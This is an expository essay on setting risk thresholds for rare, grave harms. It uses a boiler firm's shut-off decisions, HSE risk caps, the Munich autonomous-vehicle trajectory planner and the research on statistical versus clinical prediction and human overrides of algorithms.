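Governments often take *L* from the *value of a statistical life*, which is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by that reduction. If each of 100,000 people would pay 50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay 5,000,000 to prevent one death on average. Economists estimate these amounts from surveys or from people's choices, such as accepting a dangerous job for extra pay.

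The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends using cost-benefit analysis to assess how much society wants to spend on reducing the risk of deaths, given its limited resources. It also tells decision-makers to find out what the public is concerned about and why.

One objection is that the figure comes from small risks and doesn't apply to large ones. Someone who pays 50 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death would not agree to certain death for 5,000,000. The figure is therefore easier to defend for the tiny risks that most boilers pose than for a known person who is very likely to die.

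How much people will pay to reduce a risk also depends on their income. A firm that surveyed its customers district by district would probably find lower figures in poor areas, and would then tolerate more dangerous boilers there. It can avoid this by using one average for everybody. Even then, payment may be the wrong measure, because the firm is imposing the risk on someone who may demand far more to accept it than she could afford to pay to remove it.

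People also fear some deaths much more than others, so a figure based on road accidents may be wrong for people poisoned in their sleep. Spackman's *Valuation of health and safety benefits* cites research on these differences going back to 1981 and describes three studies that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) commissioned in response.

Refusing to put a figure on a death does not avoid these problems, because any threshold implies one. Rearranging the formula gives *L* = *C* × (1 − *p\**) / *p\**. If a firm counts a cold night as 500 and sets its limit at 1 in 1,000, it is valuing a death at 499,500. This is a good answer to people who want no figure, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 2 million and 10 million. That choice changes the ordinary household's threshold about fivefold, from 1 in 4,001 to 1 in 20,001, much less than the fortyfold change for a frail resident. So even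 if the firm chooses its figure carefully, its worst errors could come from not knowing who lives in the house.

### Caps in regulation

A cap on the risk to an individual can be applied without putting a price on a death. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, divides risks into three regions. If a risk is *intolerable*, the operator must reduce it "almost irrespective of cost". In the middle region, a risk is tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The operator has to show this for the particular case, giving more detail for higher risks. If a risk is *broadly acceptable*, it may be enough to follow up-to-date codes and good practice.

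The guidance takes its limits for individual risk from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* and states them as the risk of death per year. Risktec, a consultancy, lists the values generally used in hazardous industries. The maximum is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both. According to Risktec, HSE first used the 1 in 1,000 limit because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups already faced.

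The boiler firm's threshold is the same number as the public limit, but it applies to one night instead of a year. Spread evenly over a year, the public limit allows a risk of about 1 in 3.65 million a night. A steady risk of 1 in 100,000 a night is well under the firm's threshold but about 36 times the public limit.

The average British home is far below the limit. Nine deaths in five years among the 23 million homes on the gas grid is about one death a year per 13 million homes, well inside the broadly acceptable region. A cap would affect only the few homes whose risk is far above average.

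HSE did not write these limits for home boilers, so they may not apply there. *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1992), available on the website of ONR, the British nuclear regulator, explains that industry regulators do not apply exactly the same limits to all risks, because people arguably accept some hazards more readily than others.

A cap also takes no account of *C*, which could put the frail resident at greater risk. Her boiler has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing her tonight, and the cold has a 1 in 250 chance if it is shut off. If the cap covered only carbon monoxide, the firm would have to shut off the boiler and expose her to four times the risk. The cap should therefore apply to her total risk under each option. But both options would then exceed the cap, so the firm would need another rule to choose between them. With a few hours to spare, someone might find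 her a warm room elsewhere.

### The Munich planner

An automated car in traffic may have a fraction of a second to choose its path. *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) presents a program from the Technical University of Munich that plans the car's path and includes an explicit limit on risk. The program is a research result, tested in simulation. It works in four steps.

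1. The planner generates many possible paths, each with its own steering and speed, and estimates the risk to each road user on each path.
2. It sorts the paths into four *validity levels*: paths the car cannot physically drive, paths with a collision already in the plan, paths that exceed the *maximum acceptable risk*, and valid paths.
3. It takes the paths in the best level that isn't empty and calculates a cost for each.
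4. The car starts along the cheapest path, and a tenth of a second later the planner begins again.

The risk to a road user is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to that person, on a scale from 0 to 1. To estimate the probability, a neural network predicts where everyone else might be over the next two seconds. Geisslinger's dissertation *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) measures the harm as the probability of a serious injury, estimated from American crash records.

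That probability rises with the change in a person's speed during the crash. Each party's speed changes by the closing speed multiplied by the other party's share of the combined mass. If a 1,500 kg car and a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with her bicycle collide at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, her speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6. The harm formula also treats cyclists and pedestrians as unprotected, and it deliberately leaves out age and gender.

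The planner uses the highest risk to a person at any moment on a path as that person's risk for the whole path. It doesn't add up the chances of hitting that person at successive moments, because those chances are not independent.

For valid paths, the cost in step 3 combines risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. The risk part combines four of the planner's five principles, with adjustable weights:

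- The *Bayes* principle favours the path with the lowest average risk across all road users, and so the lowest total.
- The *equality* principle favours small differences between people's risks.
- The *maximin* principle favours the path on which the worst possible harm to anyone is smallest, however unlikely that harm is.
- The *responsibility* principle gives less weight to the risk of someone who has caused the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule, though it never ignores that person's risk completely.

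The fifth principle is the maximum acceptable risk itself.

Geisslinger uses invented choices to show why no single principle is enough. In one, the first option gives one person a 50% chance of the worst harm, rated 1.0, and the other person no risk. The second gives both people a 50% chance of a harm rated 0.6. The total risk is 0.5 in the first option and 0.6 in the second, so the Bayes principle favours the first, while equality and maximin favour the second. But equality can also favour much greater harm. It ranks certain harm of 1.0 to two people above a 10% chance of a harm of 0.1 to one of them, because the certain harm leaves both equally badly off.

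The cap limits how much risk the planner can take to gain speed. Geisslinger simulated a car stuck behind a slow scooter, with trucks coming the other way. The further the car fell below its target speed, the more risk the cost function allowed, and without a cap the car overtook the scooter. With a cap of 1 in 10 million, it stayed behind.

If every path puts someone above the maximum acceptable risk, the car must still choose one. Geisslinger's rule is to reconsider all the paths, ignore comfort and progress, and take the path with the lowest risk cost. Because the risk cost adds up risks across people, a cyclist whose risk is over the limit can end up with even more risk if that makes other people sufficiently safer. The equality and maximin terms give her some protection, depending on their weights, but her own risk is no longer capped.

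The limit also has the same problem with time as the boilers, because the planner applies it to a path lasting two seconds, and an hour contains 1,800 such periods. If a car's passenger faced a 1 in 100,000 risk of serious injury in each period, and the risks were independent, her risk would be about 1.8% per hour. Even with a risk of 1 in 10 million per period, it would be about 1 in 5,600 per hour.

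### What happened in the simulations

The team ran the planner through 2,000 traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. For his dissertation, Geisslinger set the weights from an online survey of 247 people, who each answered nine questions about how to distribute risk. They gave most weight to the Bayes principle (0.53), then maximin (0.35) and equality (0.12). He notes that the sample wasn't representative and that averaging the answers gives a compromise rather than a consensus.

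He compared the combined planner with versions that used only one principle, with a "selfish" version that counted only the car's own risk, and with a standard planner that had no risk term. The figures below are the total harm from all simulated crashes, without a cap.

| Planner | Harm to the automated car's side | Harm to other road users | Part of that borne by pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people | Total harm |
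|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combined | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard, no risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Including risk in the plan at all made by far the biggest difference. The combined planner caused only about 2% less total harm than the selfish one, but it more than halved the harm to vulnerable people. That advantage may depend on how the principles are weighted. In the 2022 preprint, Geisslinger and colleagues weighted them all equally, and the combined and selfish planners caused about the same harm to other road users. The team warned that it had few accidents to analyse.

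The maximin planner, which was designed to avoid the worst possible harm however unlikely it was, caused almost as much harm as a planner that ignored risk. It caused more harm to vulnerable people than the selfish planner did. This evidence comes from one simulator, but it fits the objection that giving safety strict priority leads to bad choices when every option carries some risk.

Adding a cap to the combined planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 14.13 with a limit of 1 in 1,000, to 13.32 with 1 in 10,000 and to 12.00 with 1 in 100,000. At 1 in a million, harm rose again to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the rise to the simulator, in which other drivers follow fixed routes and won't brake for a car that slows down, as real drivers usually would. The simulations therefore can't show which limit is best, and for the same reason the team couldn't test the responsibility principle.

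### Work since 2023

The preprint did not recommend a value for the maximum acceptable risk, which the team thought society should agree on. A companion paper, *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), made a first attempt to quantify an accepted risk by comparing automated cars with other kinds of transport. TUM (2023), the Munich university, also announced plans to test the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR. The dissertation, which the university accepted in April 2024, still described a test in a real vehicle as future work.

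Kirchmair and Paulo replied in the same journal with *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports the criticism that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context, and that the principles can directly oppose each other in some scenarios. Geisslinger's own examples show such conflicts, and he would say they are why the planner needs weights.

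Tolksdorf and colleagues add that the planner estimates risk only from the automated car's point of view. If the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, it estimates a low risk because it has a clear view of her, but she can't predict what it will do. They also write that the planner doesn't account for differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side. This claim seems wrong, since the planner's harm formula gives very different results for the cyclist and the car.

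They tested their own planner in 683 simulated scenarios. When it balanced the risks as estimated from both sides, the automated car took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than under a selfish setting, and the risk to each of the other road users fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. A purely altruistic setting, which ignored the car's risk, gave the worst overall result. The other vehicles did not react in these simulations either, and the team had to set by hand how uncertain other drivers would be about the car.

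Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the Munich definition of risk to train a driving program by trial and error on recorded traffic. The aim was for the program to drive well while keeping its expected total risk below a set limit. During training, the method applies a penalty for risk and raises the penalty whenever the total is over the limit. A limit on total risk therefore works much like the *L* in the break-even formula. It does not protect each person separately, because a low risk to many people can offset a high risk to one.

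### Ten deaths in 100,000 nights

All these methods need accurate estimates of very small probabilities. Suppose the boiler firm collects 100,000 boiler-nights that its model scored at almost exactly 1 in 10,000, just under the threshold, and finds that ten people died, as a calibrated model would predict. The 95% confidence interval for the true risk still runs from about 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 5,400. At the lower risk, there is about a 2.5% chance of ten or more deaths, and at the higher risk about a 2.5% chance of ten or fewer.

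The threshold is inside that range, so the firm can't tell from the data whether these boilers should be on or off. A mistake about one boiler on one night costs fairly little. Leaving it on has an expected cost from deaths of between 238 and 926, compared with 500 for shutting it off. Over 100,000 boiler-nights, though, leaving the boilers on would cost about 43 million more than shutting them off if the risk is at the top of the range.

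More data narrows the estimate slowly. To know the risk to within about 10%, the firm would need data on nearly 400 deaths, which would take almost four million boiler-nights at this level of risk.

Uncertainty about the risk matters more for a cap than for a break-even threshold. The expected cost of leaving a boiler on rises in proportion to the risk, so a firm that only wants the lowest expected cost can use its best estimate and ignore the width of the range around it. A firm that has promised to keep everyone below a cap needs some confidence that the true risk isn't above it. To be 95% confident that a risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year, the firm would need about 30,000 boiler-years without a death, and for a cap of 1 in a million it would need about three million.

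### When the model itself is wrong

A confidence interval covers only chance variation in the counts, not a fault in the model that the firm doesn't know about. At these probabilities, a rare fault can matter more than the score.

Suppose the model gives each boiler in a recently refitted group a risk of 1 in a million. In one of every thousand, the fitter has wired the sensor wrongly, so it reports a clear flue when the flue is blocked. Each of those miswired boilers has a 1 in 10 chance of killing someone tonight. The fault adds 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000, to the group's average risk, bringing it to about 1 in 9,900. That is roughly a hundred times the model's score and just over the threshold, but the firm leaves every boiler on because the score is below the threshold.

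Faults that make the score too low are especially dangerous here. When the score is 1 in a million, the true risk can be lower by at most 1 in a million, but it can be higher by almost any amount.

Faults in the other direction lead to needless shut-offs. If one sensor in 10,000 wrongly reports a blocked flue, a firm with a million boilers will get 100 false reports. Suppose one other boiler really does have a blocked flue, and has a 1 in 200 chance of killing someone. If the reports look identical, the average risk across the 101 boilers is about 1 in 20,000, and the firm should leave them all on under its own rule.

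The Munich planner has such a gap. According to Geisslinger, it accounts for uncertainty about where other road users will go, but not for errors in detecting them or in locating the car, and its predictions can underestimate the chance of a collision. If the car's sensors miss a pedestrian, the planner assigns her no risk on any path. Suppose they miss one pedestrian in 10,000, the car hits one in ten of those it misses, and each collision has a harm of 0.5. These misses add an average risk of 5 in a million per pedestrian, fifty times the cap in the scooter example.

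In one case, the risk calculated in the simulations did not match the outcome. When Geisslinger compared the 100 highest risks for each group, the automated car's were the lowest, but the car's side suffered the most harm in the crashes that followed. He explains that this was mainly because the car could also run into fixed objects and the edge of the road.

The boiler firm can look for wiring faults without waiting for deaths, because the faults are much more common. If it inspects 3,000 boilers chosen at random from those the model scores as safe, and finds no miswired sensors, it can be about 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than one in a thousand of the boilers scored as safe. It would need a separate check for each kind of fault, and it can only check for the kinds that someone has thought of.

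## Who judges the single case better: the model, the person or both together

Researchers have compared people's judgements with formulas since the 1920s, and the formulas have usually done as well or better. A person can sometimes catch a model's mistake, though. A model that scores a miswired boiler at 1 in a million will repeat that mistake every night, while an engineer who rang the household might learn within a minute that everyone there has had a headache since the refit. But the engineer will also shut off some safe boilers and leave some dangerous ones on, and if the firm gives her the final decision, it will make those mistakes too.

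### Meehl's comparison

The American psychologist Paul Meehl framed the debate in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Recht (2025) restates Meehl's question in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*: does a rule based on past frequencies or a specialist using her judgement predict more accurately when both have the same data and there are only a few possible outcomes?

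The oldest comparison dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners in Illinois by counting how many of 21 facts about each man were favourable. The facts included his age, his type of offence and whether he had ever held a job. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

Recht compares the count with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. When they expected a man to keep to his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 86% for the count. When they expected him to break it, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for the count. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) gives a slightly different account, in which three psychiatrists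 were a little more accurate than the count on successes and far less accurate on failures. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every man.

Meehl distinguished the kind of data from the way of combining it. A formula can use a human impression as easily as a test score, if someone records it. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, the formula combined 30 ratings from social histories and psychiatric examinations, some as vague as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Grove and Meehl report that the formula correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatrists did so for 52%. For patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%.

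### Hundreds of comparisons

William Grove and four colleagues later collected all the comparisons they could find in English that concerned health or human behaviour. They published the full analysis in 2000, and Grove and Meehl describe it. It covers 617 comparisons from 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis and parole to bankruptcy of firms. Grove's team left out studies in which the clinicians and the models judged different people, and comparisons in which only the clinicians could decline to predict the hard cases.

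The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies and the person in 8, while the other 64 were roughly ties. A method counted as clearly more accurate if its lead was at least roughly equivalent to getting 60% correct rather than 50%. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

The ties are stronger evidence for the formulas than they seem, because in most of the studies the clinicians had all the information that went into the formula and more, and the formula never had more than the clinicians. The eight studies in which people did better had nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and the clinicians' extra information. People may really be better at a few tasks, but nobody could tell from these eight studies which tasks those are, so they don't help a firm decide when to trust its staff.

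*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered only predictions by mental health practitioners. Across 67 studies spanning 56 years, statistical methods were again somewhat more accurate. In the strictest sample, of 48 results, their advantage was 13%. According to Recht, 52% of those results favoured the statistical method, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the clinician.

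The evidence from medicine is less one-sided. Few studies have compared diagnostic rules directly with doctors' judgement, and the rules were rarely better. Often the rules and the doctors seem to have differed mainly in how readily they called a patient ill, so one raised more false alarms and the other missed more disease. Which is preferable then depends on how bad each kind of error is, as it does for the boilers.

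Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) write in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* that the formula always predicted better when both sides had identical data. The medical exceptions they know of come from studies in which the doctor knew more. In one, a critical care specialist predicted the outcomes of gravely ill patients better than the APACHE-II scoring system, but the specialist had examined the patients and taken their histories. A later version, APACHE-III, did better than doctors at predicting which intensive care patients would survive to leave hospital.

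A firm whose engineer beats its model should find out what information she uses that the model lacks. If she can record that information on a form, the firm can add it to the model. Dawes and colleagues recommend this even for subjective impressions, because the firm can then check whether those impressions predict anything.

### Why people lose

People don't apply their own rules consistently. In a study that Grove and Meehl describe, 29 clinicians rated personality-test profiles as psychotic or neurotic, and Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's ratings without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Every formula predicted the diagnoses better than the clinician it was based on, because it gave the same weights to the same facts every time. The improvement is small, but it has turned up again in 15 studies.

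The *lens model*, a standard method for analysing judgement, shows how this happens. It breaks a judge's accuracy down as follows:

*r* = *G* × *R*ₛ × *R*ₑ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₛ²) × √(1 − *R*ₑ²)

Here *r* is the correlation between her judgements and what happens. *R*ₑ is how well the best simple formula predicts the outcome, *G* is how closely her implicit formula matches the best one, and *R*ₛ is how consistently she uses her formula. *C* covers anything useful she notices that the formulas leave out.

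Suppose an engineer has *G* = 0.9, *R*ₑ = 0.6 and *R*ₛ = 0.8, and notices nothing useful beyond what her formula captures, so *C* is zero. Her accuracy is 0.43. A program that applied her formula with perfect consistency would reach 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. To match it, she would need a *C* of about 0.23. Dawes and colleagues report that the part of people's judgement that such formulas don't capture has consistently been unrelated to accuracy, which would put *C* at about zero.

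*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies of this kind and found that the copies beat the judges overall. They found no clear evidence that the result depended on the field or on whether the judges were experts. The table shows their results for the tasks closest to grave harm.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Cases | Gain in correlation from using the copy |
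|---|---|---|---|
| Violence in the first six months of imprisonment | 9 psychologists and 9 case managers | 33 | 0.00 |
| Violence by psychiatric patients in their first week | 15 psychologists and 15 psychiatrists | 40 | 0.06 |
| The same | 5 social workers | 40 | 0.03 |
| The same | 14 students | 40 | −0.01 |
| Significant coronary artery disease | 9 physicians | 280 | 0.07 |
| Survival with Hodgkin's disease | 3 pathologists | 193 | −0.01 |

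These gains are small, and some of the samples are tiny. A formula that copies a person's judgements is also of little use if those judgements are poor. The pathologists' overall ratings of severity had almost no relation to how long patients lived, so making the ratings more consistent could help little. The pathologists had noticed useful features on the slides but had not combined them well. Dawes and colleagues point out that a formula fitted to the actual survival times, using nine features the same pathologists had rated on each slide, did predict survival modestly.

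### Recht's explanation

Recht thinks the formulas win almost by definition because of how Meehl set up the contest. There are only a few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and each side is scored by its average performance over many cases.

His proof starts by grouping together all the cases with the same recorded data. Under Meehl's rules, every case in a group must get the same prediction. Let *q* be the share of a group in which the harm happens, and suppose the score is the squared error, so that predicting *p* costs (*p* − 1)² if the harm happens and *p*² if it doesn't. The group's average cost is then

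*q*(*p* − 1)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

The expected error is lowest when the predicted probability, *p*, equals the frequency of harm in the group, *q*. The best possible prediction is therefore a statistic, and no insight into a particular case can improve on it.

Other scoring methods give the same kind of answer. With the boiler firm's costs, the best rule is to shut off a group of boilers when its *q* is above the break-even threshold. Recht calls this *metrical determinism* because the choice of score determines the best action.

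An engineer may object that a particular boiler is different from the others in its group. Meehl, who ended his book by warning that "always the actuary will have the final word," proposed counting how often she is right when she makes this objection, and ignoring her if the formula is right more often.

The proof concerns the best possible rule, which a firm doesn't actually have. Nobody knows *q* until the outcomes are in, so the firm must estimate it from past cases and hope that the future is similar. Recht warns that formulas go out of date as populations change, and that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Missing data also cause problems. The proof therefore doesn't show that a neglected ten-year-old model will beat a good engineer.

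### What changes when the harm is rare and grave

Whether the boiler poisons someone tonight is a yes-or-no question, which fits Meehl's setup well. The choice of response may not fit it, because the firm has options other than shutting off the boiler. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions like this, and he never proposed doing away with clinicians.

The need for machine-readable data is less of an obstacle than it was in 1954. Recht notes that large language models can now process detailed health records. They could also process what a worried customer tells a call centre, but they still can't use information that nobody has asked about or recorded.

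Estimating *q* is much harder when the harm is rare. Grove and Meehl point out that ten yes-or-no facts can divide people into 1,024 groups. A million boilers divided this way would average about 977 per group. At the British rate of roughly one death a year per 13 million homes, there would be one death in each group about every 13,000 years. Almost every group would have no recorded deaths, whether or not its boilers were safe. The firm would need a model that also uses data from other groups, or from near misses and physical tests.

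The engineer isn't better off, because she has seen even fewer deaths than the firm has. Feedback doesn't reliably make people as accurate as a formula. In another of Goldberg's studies, judges learned after each of 861 trials whether they had been right, and they still did much worse than a simple formula with four variables. Grove and Meehl complain that critics apply a double standard, holding problems such as small samples and a changing world against the formula but not against the clinician, who learned from the same world.

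The usual average score, the percentage of correct predictions, is also useless for rare harms. A rule that predicted "no death" for every boiler every night would be wrong about once in 4.7 billion boiler-nights, but it would never save anyone. The firm has to weight errors by how serious they are, which most of the studies in the two large reviews did not do. People who think that small benefits to others can't outweigh a grave harm to one person will also reject an average that lets them do so. Recht has some sympathy with this view. He writes that, for the people affected by a decision, its impact on the individual matters more than its impact on the average.

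Past records can make either the model or the person look better than they are. Dawes and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians poorly predicted violence on a psychiatric ward. The staff may have taken precautions with the patients they thought dangerous, and so prevented the violence they had predicted. Dawes and colleagues accept that this could explain one study, but they object to inventing a new explanation for every study in which people do worse than the model. For grave harms, though, this problem almost always arises, because people who expect a death try to prevent it.

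Very little of this research concerns deadly harm to consumers. Dawes and colleagues list ten areas in which formulas have beaten people, including heart attacks, survival, violence, bankruptcy, university grades and success in military training, but none is about a company protecting its customers. The harms in these studies are also far more common than a carbon monoxide death. In their example from Pennsylvania, about a quarter of the prisoners failed on parole within a year, so researchers could compare forecasts with outcomes after following a few hundred people, whereas the boiler firm would need to follow millions.

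### The cost of refusing a better rule

If the model is more accurate, more people will be harmed when a person decides instead. Suppose that over ten years, ten customers would die under the boiler firm's model and thirteen under its engineers, with the same number of shut-offs. If the firm keeps the engineers because customers like dealing with a human being, three more people will die, though nobody will be able to tell which deaths the model would have prevented.

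Grove and Meehl make this point against clinicians who find formulas cold and inhumane. They argue that caring about someone means wanting what is good for her, and therefore using the method most likely to benefit her. A practitioner who picks a worse method because it feels warmer is using the patient to serve his own feelings. They add that a doctor can choose penicillin because it works best on average and still be kind to the patient who takes it.

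They give a similar answer to people who say that statistics don't apply to a unique individual. Suppose a dictator forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette once, with a choice of two six-chamber revolvers, one loaded with a single round and the other with five. There is no long run over which to average, but the prisoner would still be irrational not to care which revolver he used.

The argument does not require anyone to add up harms across people. If the model lowers every household's risk, each household has reason to prefer it beforehand, and someone who takes the ex ante view can agree. The argument works less well when the gains are uneven. A model might halve the risk for most homes but double it for a few with unusual pipework that it has no data on. Those few households could reasonably object, even though fewer people would die overall. There may also be reasons for wanting a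 human decision that are unrelated to accuracy or a practitioner's feelings, and Grove and Meehl's argument doesn't address those.

### Broken legs

The best-known argument for letting people overrule a formula comes from Meehl himself. In Grove and Meehl's version, a sociologist's formula gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The sociologist should obviously ignore the formula. A *broken-leg fact* is a rare, decisive fact about one case that the model leaves out.

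Such facts may be common taken together. Suppose 200 different oddities could each make a boiler deadly, such as a bird's nest in the flue or a vent the tenant has taped over, and each is present in 1 home in 10,000. Then about 2% of the firm's million homes, or roughly 20,000, have one. Grove and Meehl take this seriously, and they reject the reply that rare facts don't matter because they are rare, since each one matters to the patient it applies to.

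Grove and Meehl answer that people see exceptions to the formula where there are none. Suppose a formula with two possible answers is right in 700 of 1,000 cases. A clinician agrees with it in 900 cases and overrides it in 100. In each of those 100, either the clinician or the formula is right. If the clinician is right in 60, the total rises to 720, and if she is right in only 40, it falls to 680. Since clinicians in the studies generally did no better than the formulas overall, Grove and Meehl conclude that their overrides must have been wrong more often than right. Clinicians don't notice this, because they remember the cases where they could have corrected the formula and forget the ones where they would have introduced an error.

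With a real broken leg, anyone can see the cast, and everyone knows that a man in a hip cast won't walk to the cinema. In most supposed broken legs, both the fact and its effect are less certain. A parole board that decides a prisoner has had a change of heart can't be sure that he has, or how much it would affect his behaviour. The boiler firm could make the same distinction. If a caller says that her alarm is sounding and her husband has collapsed, the engineer should ignore the score. A feeling that the landlord sounded evasive is much weaker evidence, so the firm would do better to record it and find out whether evasive landlords have more dangerous boilers.

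Grove and Meehl admit a weakness in their reasoning. Clinicians sometimes disagree with the formula because of a real exception (a "broken leg"), and sometimes only because they weigh the ordinary facts inconsistently. Disagreements of the second kind could be so common that they hide good results from the real exceptions. Forbidding broken-leg overrides would then make clinicians' judgements worse, because it would remove their useful corrections and leave the inconsistency. If so, Grove and Meehl would teach clinicians to follow the formula in general and depart from it only for strong reasons. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this.

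Their arithmetic also assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad, but leaving a dangerous boiler on is far worse than shutting off a safe one. Suppose the engineer shuts off 1,000 boilers that the model scored as safe. She is wrong about 999 of them, at a cost of 499,500, but she prevents one death, which the firm counts as 5,000,000. Her overrides are well worth making, even though 99.9% of them are wrong. Now suppose she leaves on 1,000 boilers that the model would have shut off. If she is right about 999 and one kills somebody, she saves 499,500 but causes a loss of 5,000,000, so she does great damage despite being right 99.9% of the time.

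A firm that cares about grave harm can allow overrides that add protection much more freely than overrides that remove it. The firm would need to see about 30,000 overrides that remove protection, without a death, to be 95% confident that the boilers left on were below its risk threshold on average.

### What happens when people may override

Some early experiments gave people a formula's answer and let them try to improve on it. Dawes and colleagues describe one in which participants had to say which of the candidates had won a "most valuable player" award in baseball. The researchers told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have given 14 correct answers. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who didn't both averaged fewer, and the knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they used the rule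 less often. Goldberg had found the same with clinicians who received a simple rule for telling psychosis from neurosis. Dawes and colleagues warn that researchers had tried this in only a few settings.

They also describe an admissions experiment in the University of Oregon's psychology programme. Dawes had found that a cut-off based on grades and test scores would have removed 55% of applicants, none of whom the committee had accepted. Before relying on it, he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but secretly included some below it who seemed to have special strengths. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have any chance of admission. For every apparent exception below the cut-off, there was someone above it with a comparable strength. The cut-off therefore agreed with the committee's judgement, but the experiment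 didn't test whether that judgement was right.

Bail decisions provide larger and more recent evidence. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied American judges who see an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it from differences between judges. When overriding the algorithm, 10% of the judges did better than it would have done. The other 90% did worse, and most of them made overrides that were no better than random.

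This partly fills the gap that Grove and Meehl pointed out. A minority of judges in the study made useful overrides, which an average over all the judges would have hidden. Angelova and her colleagues found some evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and that the others overreacted to striking events.

*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) uses a randomised trial of about 1,900 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge received a risk-assessment tool's recommendation in a randomly chosen set of cases and decided the rest without it. The recommendations did not make decisions on cash bail any more accurate. Replacing the judge with either the tool or a large language model would have made the decisions worse.

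The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different courts and tools and measure success differently. A tool's recommendation also depends on the limit somebody has set for it. If that limit is too strict, a judge who ignores the recommendation can do better even when the underlying scores are good. A firm therefore can't assume from the bail research that its model will do better than its staff, or the reverse.

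Overrides can be most valuable when the model has a fault. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A program shows them a risk score for each report, but a technical error had caused it to miscalculate some scores without the staff knowing. They were still less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

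Of these studies, this one comes closest to the case of the miswired boilers. The staff could catch the errors because they had other information about the family. The boiler engineer would have a similar chance of catching an error only if she saw more than the sensor reading and the score. However, the study measures whether the staff departed from wrong scores, not whether children came to less harm as a result.

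### Trusting the model too much or too little

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments with 370 separate results. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision. When people alone did better than the AI, the combination tended to do better still, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse.

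The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they don't include current AI systems. But as a system improves, the AI alone outperforms people on more tasks, and on such tasks people's changes made the results worse on average. A firm therefore needs reviewers who can recognise the cases they judge better than the AI does.

People sometimes trust a machine too much, which researchers call *automation bias*. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These volunteers missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its wrong advice even when other instruments, which they knew to be completely reliable, contradicted it. They did worse at the monitoring task than volunteers who had no aid.

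*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, let some people watch an algorithm make forecasts before choosing between it and a human forecaster. Those who saw it make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they also saw it do better than the human. People seemed to forgive the human's mistakes more easily than the algorithm's.

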